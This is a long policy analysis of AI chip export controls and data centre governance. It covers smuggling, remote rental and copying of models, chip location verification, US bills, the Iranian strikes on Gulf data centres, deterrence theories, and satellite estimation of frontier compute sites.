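Exporters need a US licence to ship the most powerful chips to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from some close partners. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil are in none of these groups, so local companies there could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence until 19 November 2026, when a new rule added a licence requirement for all five countries because of the risk of diversion. The rule exempts buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the shipment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI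 chips abroad*, expects much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres. The exemption gives Malaysian officials who want chips quickly a good reason to invite an American cloud company.

A Chinese company can't avoid the controls by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply chips anywhere outside the United States to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. In 2025 it became unclear whether this requirement still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had absorbed it and BIS then announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that exporters still needed the licences. A BIS spokesperson told Tolomia (2026) that this only clarified existing rules. But some exporters had been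 unsure enough to ask, so others may well have shipped chips without a licence in the meantime. BIS let legitimate data centre operators keep using the chips they had. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance covered servers containing the chips.

| Buyer and site | Licence needed for Nvidia's newest chips? |
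|---|---|
| Chinese company, in China | Yes, and BIS would normally refuse |
| Chinese company's subsidiary, in Malaysia | Yes, and BIS would normally refuse |
| Malaysian company, in Malaysia | Yes, since November 2026 |
| American cloud company, in Malaysia | No, but the exporter must report the shipment |
| Approved company, in the UAE | No |
| Japanese company, in Japan | No |

The last three buyers could still need a licence if they rented a lot of compute to Chinese companies.

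### Smuggled chips

Nvidia sells most of its chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into servers for data centres and cloud companies. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting servers into China from further down the supply chain (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He also said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them.

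The largest known prosecution began in March 2026, when the Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026). At Epoch AI's average prices, $2.5 billion would buy the servers and networking for a site of almost 100 MW, about as much as G42's 2025 licence allowed. Prosecutors allege that the defendants used dummy servers to fool inspectors. In December 2025, the department had announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips.

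Prosecutions reveal only the smuggling that investigators have found. In a 2025 study, CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s at one site, they could complete the 10²⁷-operation training run from the earlier example in a little over 100 days at 8-bit precision. But smuggled chips probably arrive in small lots for many buyers, so a single developer probably could not use them all together.

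BIS has few people to check where the chips went. The CNAS study found that BIS had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress has since increased the bureau's budget, so it may have more now. An officer who visited one site a week could inspect a large campus every month, but would need about two years to visit 100 small data centres.

A campus also lets inspectors compare chip purchases with electricity use. If a company had bought 35,000 GB300s, which need very roughly 90 MW, and its building drew only 20 MW, most of the chips would be idle or somewhere else. This check doesn't work for a few hundred chips in a rented room. A rack of 72 accelerators is also hard to remove because it weighs well over a tonne, whereas two people with a van can move an ordinary eight-chip server.

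A large site does make small thefts easier to hide. An operator with 400,000 chips might replace thousands of faulty ones every year, and 500 stolen chips could go unnoticed among them unless inspectors also accounted for the broken ones. The alleged dummy servers suggest that inspectors also need to see the chips run a workload, since counting machines isn't enough.

Even Nvidia has difficulty tracking small intermediaries. Huang told the senators that the company was still investigating firms linked to Singapore-based Megaspeed and had learned of some affiliates from recent press reports. The Information attributes more than $7 billion in chip sales to China to Huang's ties with a former Megaspeed executive, in a headline that appears alongside its article *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence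 of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

### Rented chips

A Chinese company can use a chip without smuggling it by renting one in another country and logging in from China. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a data centre in Jakarta, where the Shanghai company INF Tech was renting them. The newspaper reported in March 2026 that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia. That would be enough to complete the example run in five or six months.

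Such rentals were generally legal at the time. The November rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments, according to BIS (2026). But existing law controls exports of goods, software and technology, and logging in to a computer doesn't fit easily into any of those categories. The rule therefore applies when someone delivers the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with a headquarters or parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

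This threshold is low, equal to about 760 H100s or three or four racks of Nvidia's newest chips. INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta would be more than seven times over it. A customer with 760 H100s would need about six months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and half a century to complete the example run.

The threshold applies to each data centre, or to a group of "linked" data centres that operate as one. Forty unconnected sites could each rent 700 H100s to Chinese companies, 28,000 in total, without any site crossing the threshold. These sites would work well for inference, but to train one large model the customer would have to connect them, and they would then probably count as linked. This is less certain if the sites belong to different operators and the customer connects them with its own software.

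On a large campus, one company has all the customer records. A tenant training a frontier model there is hard to overlook because it uses a big share of the site, but one just above the threshold could easily be missed, since 760 H100s would be less than a thousandth of the full Stargate UAE. The same tenant might fill a small data centre, where an inspector would notice it, but may never visit. At either kind of site, a Chinese customer can also conceal its identity by using a company from another country. Huang told the committee that Nvidia finds it hard to know who the end users are when they are not its own customers.

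Data centres that already had Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that plans to expand, but much less so for one that has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so operators may challenge them.

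BIS can put more pressure on an operator by adding it to the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that exporters can't supply without a licence. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS warned in May 2025 that it could list foreign companies for training AI models for Chinese customers if those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, even if the companies hadn't broken an export rule.

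A rule would extend such blacklists to affiliates of the listed companies, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delays it until 10 January 2027. The delay matters less for AI chips than for other goods, because the headquarters test already covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

The rule also seems not to cover data centres in the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and delivering a chip to Virginia is none of these. If that reading is right, a Chinese company could still rent American chips in the United States, though the US government could monitor this more easily than a rental in Jakarta.

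### Copied models

Export controls have the least effect once a company has trained a model. A model like LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 terabytes of weights, which a company could send from Malaysia to Inner Mongolia in about two minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, or in less than four hours over an ordinary one-gigabit connection. The company could then run the model on Huawei's chips.

US law now restricts transfers of AI model weights less than it did on paper in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule created an export classification for the weights of certain models, and the November rule abolished that classification. Other restrictions, such as those on military uses, may still apply to some transfers.

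The operator of a large campus can afford guards, restricted rooms and staff who look for unusual downloads, which may protect an American developer's model from theft. These measures do little to stop a tenant from downloading its own model. Spreading training over several countries makes theft easier, because each site may hold a complete copy of the weights and has its own staff with access to the machines.

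| Failure | One large audited campus | Many small centres in several countries |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Inspectors can test the racks and compare them with power use, but may miss small thefts | Few inspections, and servers that are easy to resell |
| Remote access | One set of customer records; large tenants are conspicuous | Sites can stay below the threshold individually |
| Transfer of a model | Better protection against theft, but not against a tenant copying its own model | More copies to steal and more people with access |

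### Can a chip prove where it is?

The most promising way to check a chip's location remotely is to time its answers. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

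Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be across the strait in Johor. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so light would need about 13 milliseconds to get there and back. A correctly signed answer within 13 milliseconds proves that the chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. A chip in Johor should answer within a few milliseconds, which leaves a comfortable margin.

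A trusted server can check a chip's location by timing its signed reply. Signals in fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take the shortest route, so a chip looks further away than it is. It can't look closer unless someone has stolen its key or can make it sign from elsewhere. The method is less reliable near China's border. Hanoi is only about 150 km from the border, so even a server in the city leaves a margin of just one millisecond. A campus needs only one trusted server nearby, whereas scattered sites need them in several countries.

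If a smuggler keeps a chip offline, its failure to respond is suspicious but doesn't reveal where it has gone. Timing checks can locate a chip but can't identify the customer using it, so a chip in Johor that a Shanghai company rents would pass every test.

Huang says Nvidia's own system, Fleet Intelligence, can help detect and prevent smuggling. He also told the senators that some customers and countries might not accept it, and smugglers will presumably refuse it as long as buyers have that choice.

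### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would make some kind of check compulsory. It could be an inspection, an attestation by the company or a signal from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These options differ greatly in strength. An attestation relies on the company's word, and a company that smuggles chips is likely to lie about them.

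*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. Any one of the options would satisfy the law, and the Commerce Department would choose which. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise visits, so a company could prepare for them. The objection is good, and the dummy-server case strengthens it. The bill would also give the department up to a year to impose the requirement, and many unprotected chips could be exported in that time.

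The industry disagrees about whether the signals would work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Three security companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, support the bill and argue that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales. Sputnik notes that they develop location technology and would profit from it. The physics is simple enough that Foster's account seems more plausible than the association's, at least for new chips. Preventing tampering is probably the harder engineering problem.

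The Remote Access Security Act would cover rented chips by extending export control law to remote access. BIS could then regulate that access even when no chips are delivered. This could help with machines already installed abroad, where the November rule is weakest. The House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026.

Three chip bills are likely to become part of the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The main bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act was also a candidate for the package, and the Remote Access Security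 Act may be in it too. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three bills have a good chance of becoming law, but none had done so as of 4 December.

### Beijing can refuse chips too

Congress wants to block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, but the Trump administration allows sales of the older H200. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can read stored data, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits, with the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. Blackwell data centre chips generally exceed both. The government raised tariffs on chips in this performance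 range at the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

The new policy applies only to shipments to China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in other countries, so Alibaba has a better chance of getting H200s for Ulanqab than for Johor. This is strange for enforcement, because it encourages Chinese companies to put American chips in the country where American inspectors have the least access. The policy makes some sense if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from building capacity abroad, where they could also rent Blackwell chips.

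The licences don't help Nvidia if Beijing keeps the chips out. Reuters reported in mid-January that Chinese customs officials had told agents that H200s could not enter the country. Two weeks later, it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand, mainly for three large internet companies. Even 300,000 H200s would equal about 14% of China's AI computing capacity in June 2026. Washington still allows H200 sales case by case, but it is unclear how many chips have reached China. State-funded data centres can't use them because Beijing bans foreign chips there.

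The US can make Huawei's chips harder to produce, but it can't keep them out of Chinese data centres by refusing licences. Under US rules, chip factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI accelerators, unless the designer has US approval or the companies can show otherwise. The November rule leaves them fewer ways to show that a chip isn't restricted. But this control depends on where the factories are, and it does little to stop a Chinese factory that already has the machines it needs.

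China may soon restrict its own exports too. In October 2026 it published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some for models and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model in a data centre abroad, but not to offer it to foreign users through a website or an app. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk reported in October that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

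These rules would give Chinese developers another reason to keep their models in China. A company that wanted to run a restricted model on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia could need the Chinese government's permission, and the data centre's owner might need a US licence. If the company served Malaysian users from Inner Mongolia instead, it would need neither. The computing-cluster entries could also slow Chinese companies that want to build large sites for foreign governments, though much depends on the final wording.

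### Do exports to partners lock in influence or leak capability?

The case for exporting chips is that customers come to depend on Nvidia's software and need new chips every few years, and Washington can block those sales. If they bought from Huawei, Beijing would have that power instead. BIS says it is committed to promoting American technology worldwide, and Huang argued at the hearing that American companies should be allowed to compete abroad by selling older chips.

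Opponents reply that a chip provides computing power for years, whatever happens to the relationship. Its owner can rent it to a Chinese company or let it be diverted to another country. Senator Katie Britt told Huang that supporting chip sales to China despite the security threat was "totally unacceptable".

The argument that selling chips keeps buyers dependent on the US is much stronger for the UAE, which has no chip industry, than for China, which has its own chips and is trying to stop depending on American ones. Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that it takes lock-in seriously too, although it may also be protecting Huawei's sales. Selling H200s to China therefore gives it computing power now in return for American influence that Beijing is working to remove.

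It is doubtful that Huawei could replace the American chips that Washington withholds over the next few years, though supporters of exports tend to assume it would. China wants to expand its own AI computing about four and a half times by 2030, and Huawei will struggle to meet that demand while also supplying large campuses abroad. Refusing a licence now is therefore less likely to drive a partner to Huawei than refusing one after Chinese production has caught up.

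The new licence requirement for the five countries should provide some evidence. If Malaysian companies that can't get Nvidia chips start ordering Huawei's in large numbers, the requirement will have reduced US influence. If they lease their buildings to American cloud companies instead, the requirement will have moved the chips to operators the US government can regulate.

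## What happens when AI data centres become military targets?

A country that hosts foreign-run data centres can be attacked because of the operator's nationality. In 2026 Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and some customers' data was permanently lost. The strikes have raised the cost of building in the Gulf but have not stopped construction. They also complicate plans for international AI agreements, because an enemy can find a site that a government declares to inspectors.

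### The strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February. On 1 March Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another exploded near a third in Bahrain, damaging it. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, calls this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, described structural damage and power loss in a statement reported in Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Water from fire suppression caused further damage in some places. About 60 services failed, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*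 (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages reached banking and payments.

AWS badly underestimated the damage. It first said recovery would take several hours, then "at least a day", according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that on 15 September AWS announced it could not restore anything held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. Most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups by then. AWS was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for reopening.

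Cloud companies prepare for losing a building by dividing each region into zones with separate power and network connections, so that a fire in one should not affect the others. If each of three zones had a 1% chance of failing in a given month, for unrelated reasons, all three would fail together about once in a million months. But an attacker can hit several zones on the same night. The March drones knocked out two of the three UAE zones at once, and the damage in Bahrain exceeded what AWS had designed its multi-zone services to survive, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

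Iran's Revolutionary Guards then published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that they planned to strike, including some belonging to Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). They also released a video threatening Stargate UAE, but have apparently not hit it. At the start of April, another strike reportedly damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain (Pattanaik, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, 2026).

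A June agreement between the United States and Iran collapsed within days, and on 21 July Iran fired cruise missiles at Amazon's sites in Bahrain. State media claimed that the missiles, fired in retaliation for the American bombing of an unfinished nuclear plant, had destroyed their target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. Satellite images show damage at two sites, in Zallaq and Askar, which supports part of the claim, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. The servers there had been offline since March, so the July attack probably delayed rebuilding more than it disrupted customers. The United States has also attacked an Iranian data centre, CNN reports.

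The threats have continued. In October Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened cables, data centres and AI facilities across the region if heavy fighting resumed (Associated Press, *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities*, 2026). He claimed such attacks could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 30 November 2026). Stephen N R (2026), in *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare*, notes that Rezaei offered no evidence and that much of the American industry is not in the Middle East. About three-quarters of the world's compute is in the United States or controlled by its companies, so Iran could do far more damage to the Gulf's AI plans than to America's.

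### Is a commercial data centre a lawful target?

Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker may strike a civilian building only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. The expected harm to civilians must also not be excessive. Iran says Amazon's cloud supports American military intelligence. Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but the contract doesn't show that the buildings in Bahrain were used for any military work.

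Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because the same racks can serve an air force and a bank. Iran could make the same argument about Stargate UAE, which Oracle is due to help operate. The Emirati government might know too little about the customers' work to rebut it.

### What the risk costs

Before the war, the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100 MW data centre, slightly less than the two years typical in the United States, according to an economic model by two contributors to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). If the war delays construction by six months, raises construction costs other than computing equipment by 10%, and adds annual war insurance of 0.5% of capital cost, the return on a data centre in the UAE probably falls below the return in the United States.

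Based on Epoch AI's average costs, a 100 MW site would cost roughly $3.8 billion, including $2.6 billion for servers and networking.

| Assumption | Rough extra cost for a 100 MW site |
|---|---|
| Six-month delay | Up to $260 million, if the chips sit idle and lose their value evenly over five years |
| 10% on other construction | $120 million |
| Insurance at 0.5% a year | $19 million a year, or $95 million over five years |

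The delay matters most if the operator has already bought the chips. An operator that can postpone the purchase loses much less.

The insurance figure looks low for a country under attack. An annual premium of 0.5% covers an insurer's expected losses only if total destruction happens less than once in 200 years, but Iran disabled a whole Amazon region within months. At 2% a year, insurance would cost $380 million over five years, more than the delay would. CNN reports that some insurers won't cover certain risks.

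The three assumptions also leave out the cost of protecting the site. Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, estimates that walls and armour for servers could add 5–7%, according to *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues. If that applies to the total cost, it would add between $190 million and $270 million for the same site. An insurance executive told CNN that there is little anyone can do to harden these buildings against bombs and drones. Panels might stop fragments from a near miss like the one in Bahrain in March, but they would do little against a cruise missile.

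The UAE is also considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. These would protect the chips much better, but an attacker could still stop a site by destroying its substation or its cooling equipment, since 100 MW of computing produces 100 MW of heat that has to escape at the surface.

Other omitted factors favour the Gulf. An American project that waits years for a grid connection, or loses a local vote, could easily fall further behind than a Gulf project delayed six months by war. A state-owned fund may accept a lower return in exchange for influence. If the war ends soon, a company that starts building now would pay the extra insurance for only a small part of the site's life.

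Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argued in May that Iran had tried and failed to make investors hesitate. Construction in Abu Dhabi has continued, and Amazon plans to offer up to 50 MW in Saudi Arabia by 2028. But Tom's Hardware reported in September that OpenAI still had not signed a lease for its one-fifth share of the Abu Dhabi campus. The war may not be the reason, since OpenAI has pulled back from other foreign sites too. An adviser to data centre operators told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred while international ones were split. Soliman therefore seems right about the Gulf governments, but less clearly right about the foreign tenants they need.

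### Does China build inland for protection?

Bahrain and Abu Dhabi are both within about 250 km of the Iranian coast, a distance that a drone flying at 180 km an hour covers in under an hour and a half. China's hub at Qingyang, in Gansu, is protected by what military planners call strategic depth. It is about 1,000 km from the sea, so the same drone would need more than five hours to reach it and would have to cross several provinces full of air defences.

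China may have chosen inland sites for its computing hubs to protect them from attack, and there is a precedent. From 1964, Mao Zedong's government moved arms factories and heavy industry into the interior, including Guizhou and Gansu, because it feared war with the United States and later with the Soviet Union. Both provinces now have a computing hub.

But that conclusion is an inference from maps and history. None of the four agencies that created the hubs is military, and the government has justified the policy mainly on economic grounds. China's armed forces may well value the hubs' location, but this would not show that military considerations influenced the choice.

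The pattern of building only partly fits the military explanation. Three of the eight hubs are on the coast or around Beijing, and even Ulanqab is fairly close to the capital. A planner worried mainly about missiles would also avoid putting hundreds of thousands of racks in one city. Whatever the policy's purpose, distance inland would be a useful by-product, although it protects much less against American bombers and long-range missiles than against cheap drones.

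### Deterrence by threat to data centres

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose that the vulnerability of data centres could prevent an AI race. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

The argument starts from the possibility that AI far more capable than humans would give one state a decisive advantage over the others. A government that saw a rival getting close to building such AI would have a strong reason to sabotage the rival's project. If both governments expect this, neither gains much by racing. The sabotage could begin covertly, with an attack that degrades a training run or makes chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks would come next, and physical attacks on data centres would follow only if the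 cyberattacks failed.

The three authors want governments to make this ladder explicit and to improve their cyberattacks, so they rarely need missiles. They also advise building large AI data centres away from cities, so a physical attack would kill fewer people. China's sites in Inner Mongolia roughly fit that advice, but Colossus 2 in Memphis doesn't.

Building data centres in remote areas protects residents from attacks on them, but it doesn't protect people who rely on their services. Iran's drone strikes on data centres disrupted banks and payments. A government could also be more willing to attack a remote site because it expects fewer deaths, which would make threats to attack more credible but war more likely.

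A harder problem is knowing when to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence needs red lines that the other side can monitor. A dangerous training run can look much like a busy chatbot service from outside. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that spying on most AI companies is easy and that greater transparency would help. If a rival knows which project is dangerous, it can leave ordinary AI services alone. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that projects must be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals, yet open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them.

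Better protection could therefore make the arrangement less stable. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to a race, but concedes that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missile attacks, which risk nuclear escalation. It also expects that better algorithms, better chips and distributed training will eventually let developers advance frontier AI without big data centres. An attacker would then have no obvious target. Even now, developers can restart from saved copies, so an attacker would have to destroy the chips or attack repeatedly.

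The war with Iran shows that a state will bomb data centres, but it is weak evidence about whether a state would do so in peacetime or to stop a training run. Iran was already at war and wanted to cause economic pain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that past sabotage has mostly happened in wartime and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China.

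The war complicates a theory about two rivals with data centres at home. If an American company trained its best model in Abu Dhabi, China could attack the project without striking American soil. Beijing might find that threat easier to carry out, and the UAE would suffer the damage from a dispute between two other countries.

### Would declaring a site make it easier to attack?

An agreement to limit frontier training would probably require each state to declare its large data centres, and the declaration would also help an enemy choose targets. The UAE is already moving towards secrecy. Its AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said in September that the country would change its requirements for data centres and stop promoting their locations (Stan, 2026, *UAE minister*).

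It is probably too late to keep the locations of large sites secret. Two presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus in public, and analysts can find buildings of that size in commercial satellite images. Withholding locations from the start doesn't seem to help much either. Amazon doesn't normally publish the addresses of its data centres, but Iran hit two of them directly within days of the war's start.

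The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same conflict over nuclear weapons. Under the 1991 START treaty, they exchanged the coordinates of their missile silos. Each side could already see the other's silos from space, so the exchange revealed little and gave inspectors a list to check. However, data centres, unlike silos, are not built to survive attack.

An enemy that knew a data centre's location could do more damage with fewer missiles if it also knew which substation feeds which hall, where the backup cooling is or which building holds the newest chips. A treaty could have states declare the location and total capacity of each site, and let inspectors see other details only during visits. Some risk would remain, because a declaration shared between Washington and Beijing could leak to a third country such as Iran.

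The conflict is most serious for small sites. A 20 MW data centre looks like many others, so declaring that it contains AI chips would give an attacker new information. Inspectors would also most need governments to declare these sites, because they are the hardest to find from outside. If governments respond to the strikes by spreading their chips over many ordinary-looking buildings, as officials are considering for the rest of the Abu Dhabi campus, they will lose less in any one attack but have more to reveal under an agreement.

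## Can other countries detect where frontier AI is being trained?

Other countries can find most data centres big enough for frontier training, because the cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. They usually can't tell from outside whether a developer is training a model there or answering customers' requests. An undeclared project in smaller buildings would be much harder to find, especially if the host government were running it.

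### What is visible from outside?

A large data centre is easiest to follow while it is being built. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame and a flat roof, and then install equipment around the building. Cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Epoch AI uses free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites to spot cleared land and new roofs. It also buys sharper images, in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less, to count the fans.

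Public records reveal some of what the images don't show. An American air-quality permit usually lists the number and size of the backup generators, whose total capacity is often close to the site's peak power. Utilities also disclose some of their contracts. In May 2025, Memphis's utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW at its first Colossus site and had asked for another 150 MW.

Images can also show that an announcement is wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of Khazna's data centre in Ajman, in the UAE, with the company's press releases. On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines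 at Colossus, where the permits covered 15.

### From cooling fans to computing power

Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity of a site in five steps.

1. Find the site. Researchers narrow the search to a town or county using news, permits and company statements, then look through images. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they found freshly cleared land with buildings like those at a known Amazon site in Indiana.
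2. Measure the cooling. A statistical model based on hundreds of products converts the type of unit and the number and size of its fans into cooling capacity.
3. Convert cooling into IT power, the electricity that the servers and network equipment use: IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.
4. Estimate the number of chips. Researchers infer the type of chip from the owner and the opening date, unless the company has disclosed it. Then: number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overheads).
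5. Multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, and divide by the speed of an H100.

At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, and the water flow stated in a permit for the site implies about 212 MW.

Most estimates are less precise than that. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. When it compared its model's estimates with other available figures, they were between 77% and 118% of those figures, but it had used the same data to adjust the model, so this isn't an independent test. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI's first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin was an unrealistic 1.5 GW because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

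The type of chip matters even more. The table compares two Chinese sites with Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry and its August figures for Colossus 2.

| Site | Likely chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 190 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Google Omaha | Google's own | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
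| Colossus 2 | Newer Nvidia chips | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |

An analyst who measured the power perfectly but guessed the wrong chip could still be wrong about the computing capacity by a factor of six.

The researchers also have to judge when a building starts operating. At Horinger, Epoch AI checked satellite images for parked cars, water vapour above the cooling towers, and the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in the images. In March 2026 one building had its cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not count it as fully operational until May.

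### How much is missing?

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that an earlier dataset covered only 10–20%. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's count have a total of 15.1 GW of IT power. If these percentages also apply to power, the missing sites have about 18 GW, with a range of 4 to 35 GW.

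Most of that capacity probably isn't secret. Many sites under 100 MW are too small to attract much attention, and a standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside. An intelligence agency with its own satellites and informants would presumably find many more sites than a non-profit can.

The gaps are worse in China. Chinese substations are often inside buildings, and Epoch AI has found permits harder to obtain in some countries than in the United States. Epoch AI's entries for Horinger, Zhangbei and the VNET campus in Ulanqab add up to 236,000 H100-equivalents, about 11% of China's official total for June 2026. It has studied other Chinese sites too, but much of the country's computing capacity has yet to be found.

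Official figures can help check these estimates, but the two don't always agree. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* gives Ulanqab 172,000 petaflops of operational capacity, more than 95% of it for AI. The VNET campus alone, at 123,000 H100-equivalents, would account for about three-quarters of that capacity, although Alibaba and others also have data centres in the city. Either the officials count chips differently or Epoch AI's estimate is too high.

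### How conspicuous is a frontier run?

With H100 chips and 16-bit arithmetic, the example run of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days needs about 320,000 chips and 450 MW. A site that size would be almost as big as the fifth largest in Epoch AI's data, DayOne's 473 MW campus in Johor, and would be very hard to overlook. But most frontier runs probably now use 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the requirement to about 160,000 H100s and 225 MW. Newer chips reduce the power needed to between 165 and 190 MW, slightly more than the database's average of 157 MW per site. The building would still be visible in satellite images, but it would look like dozens of others.

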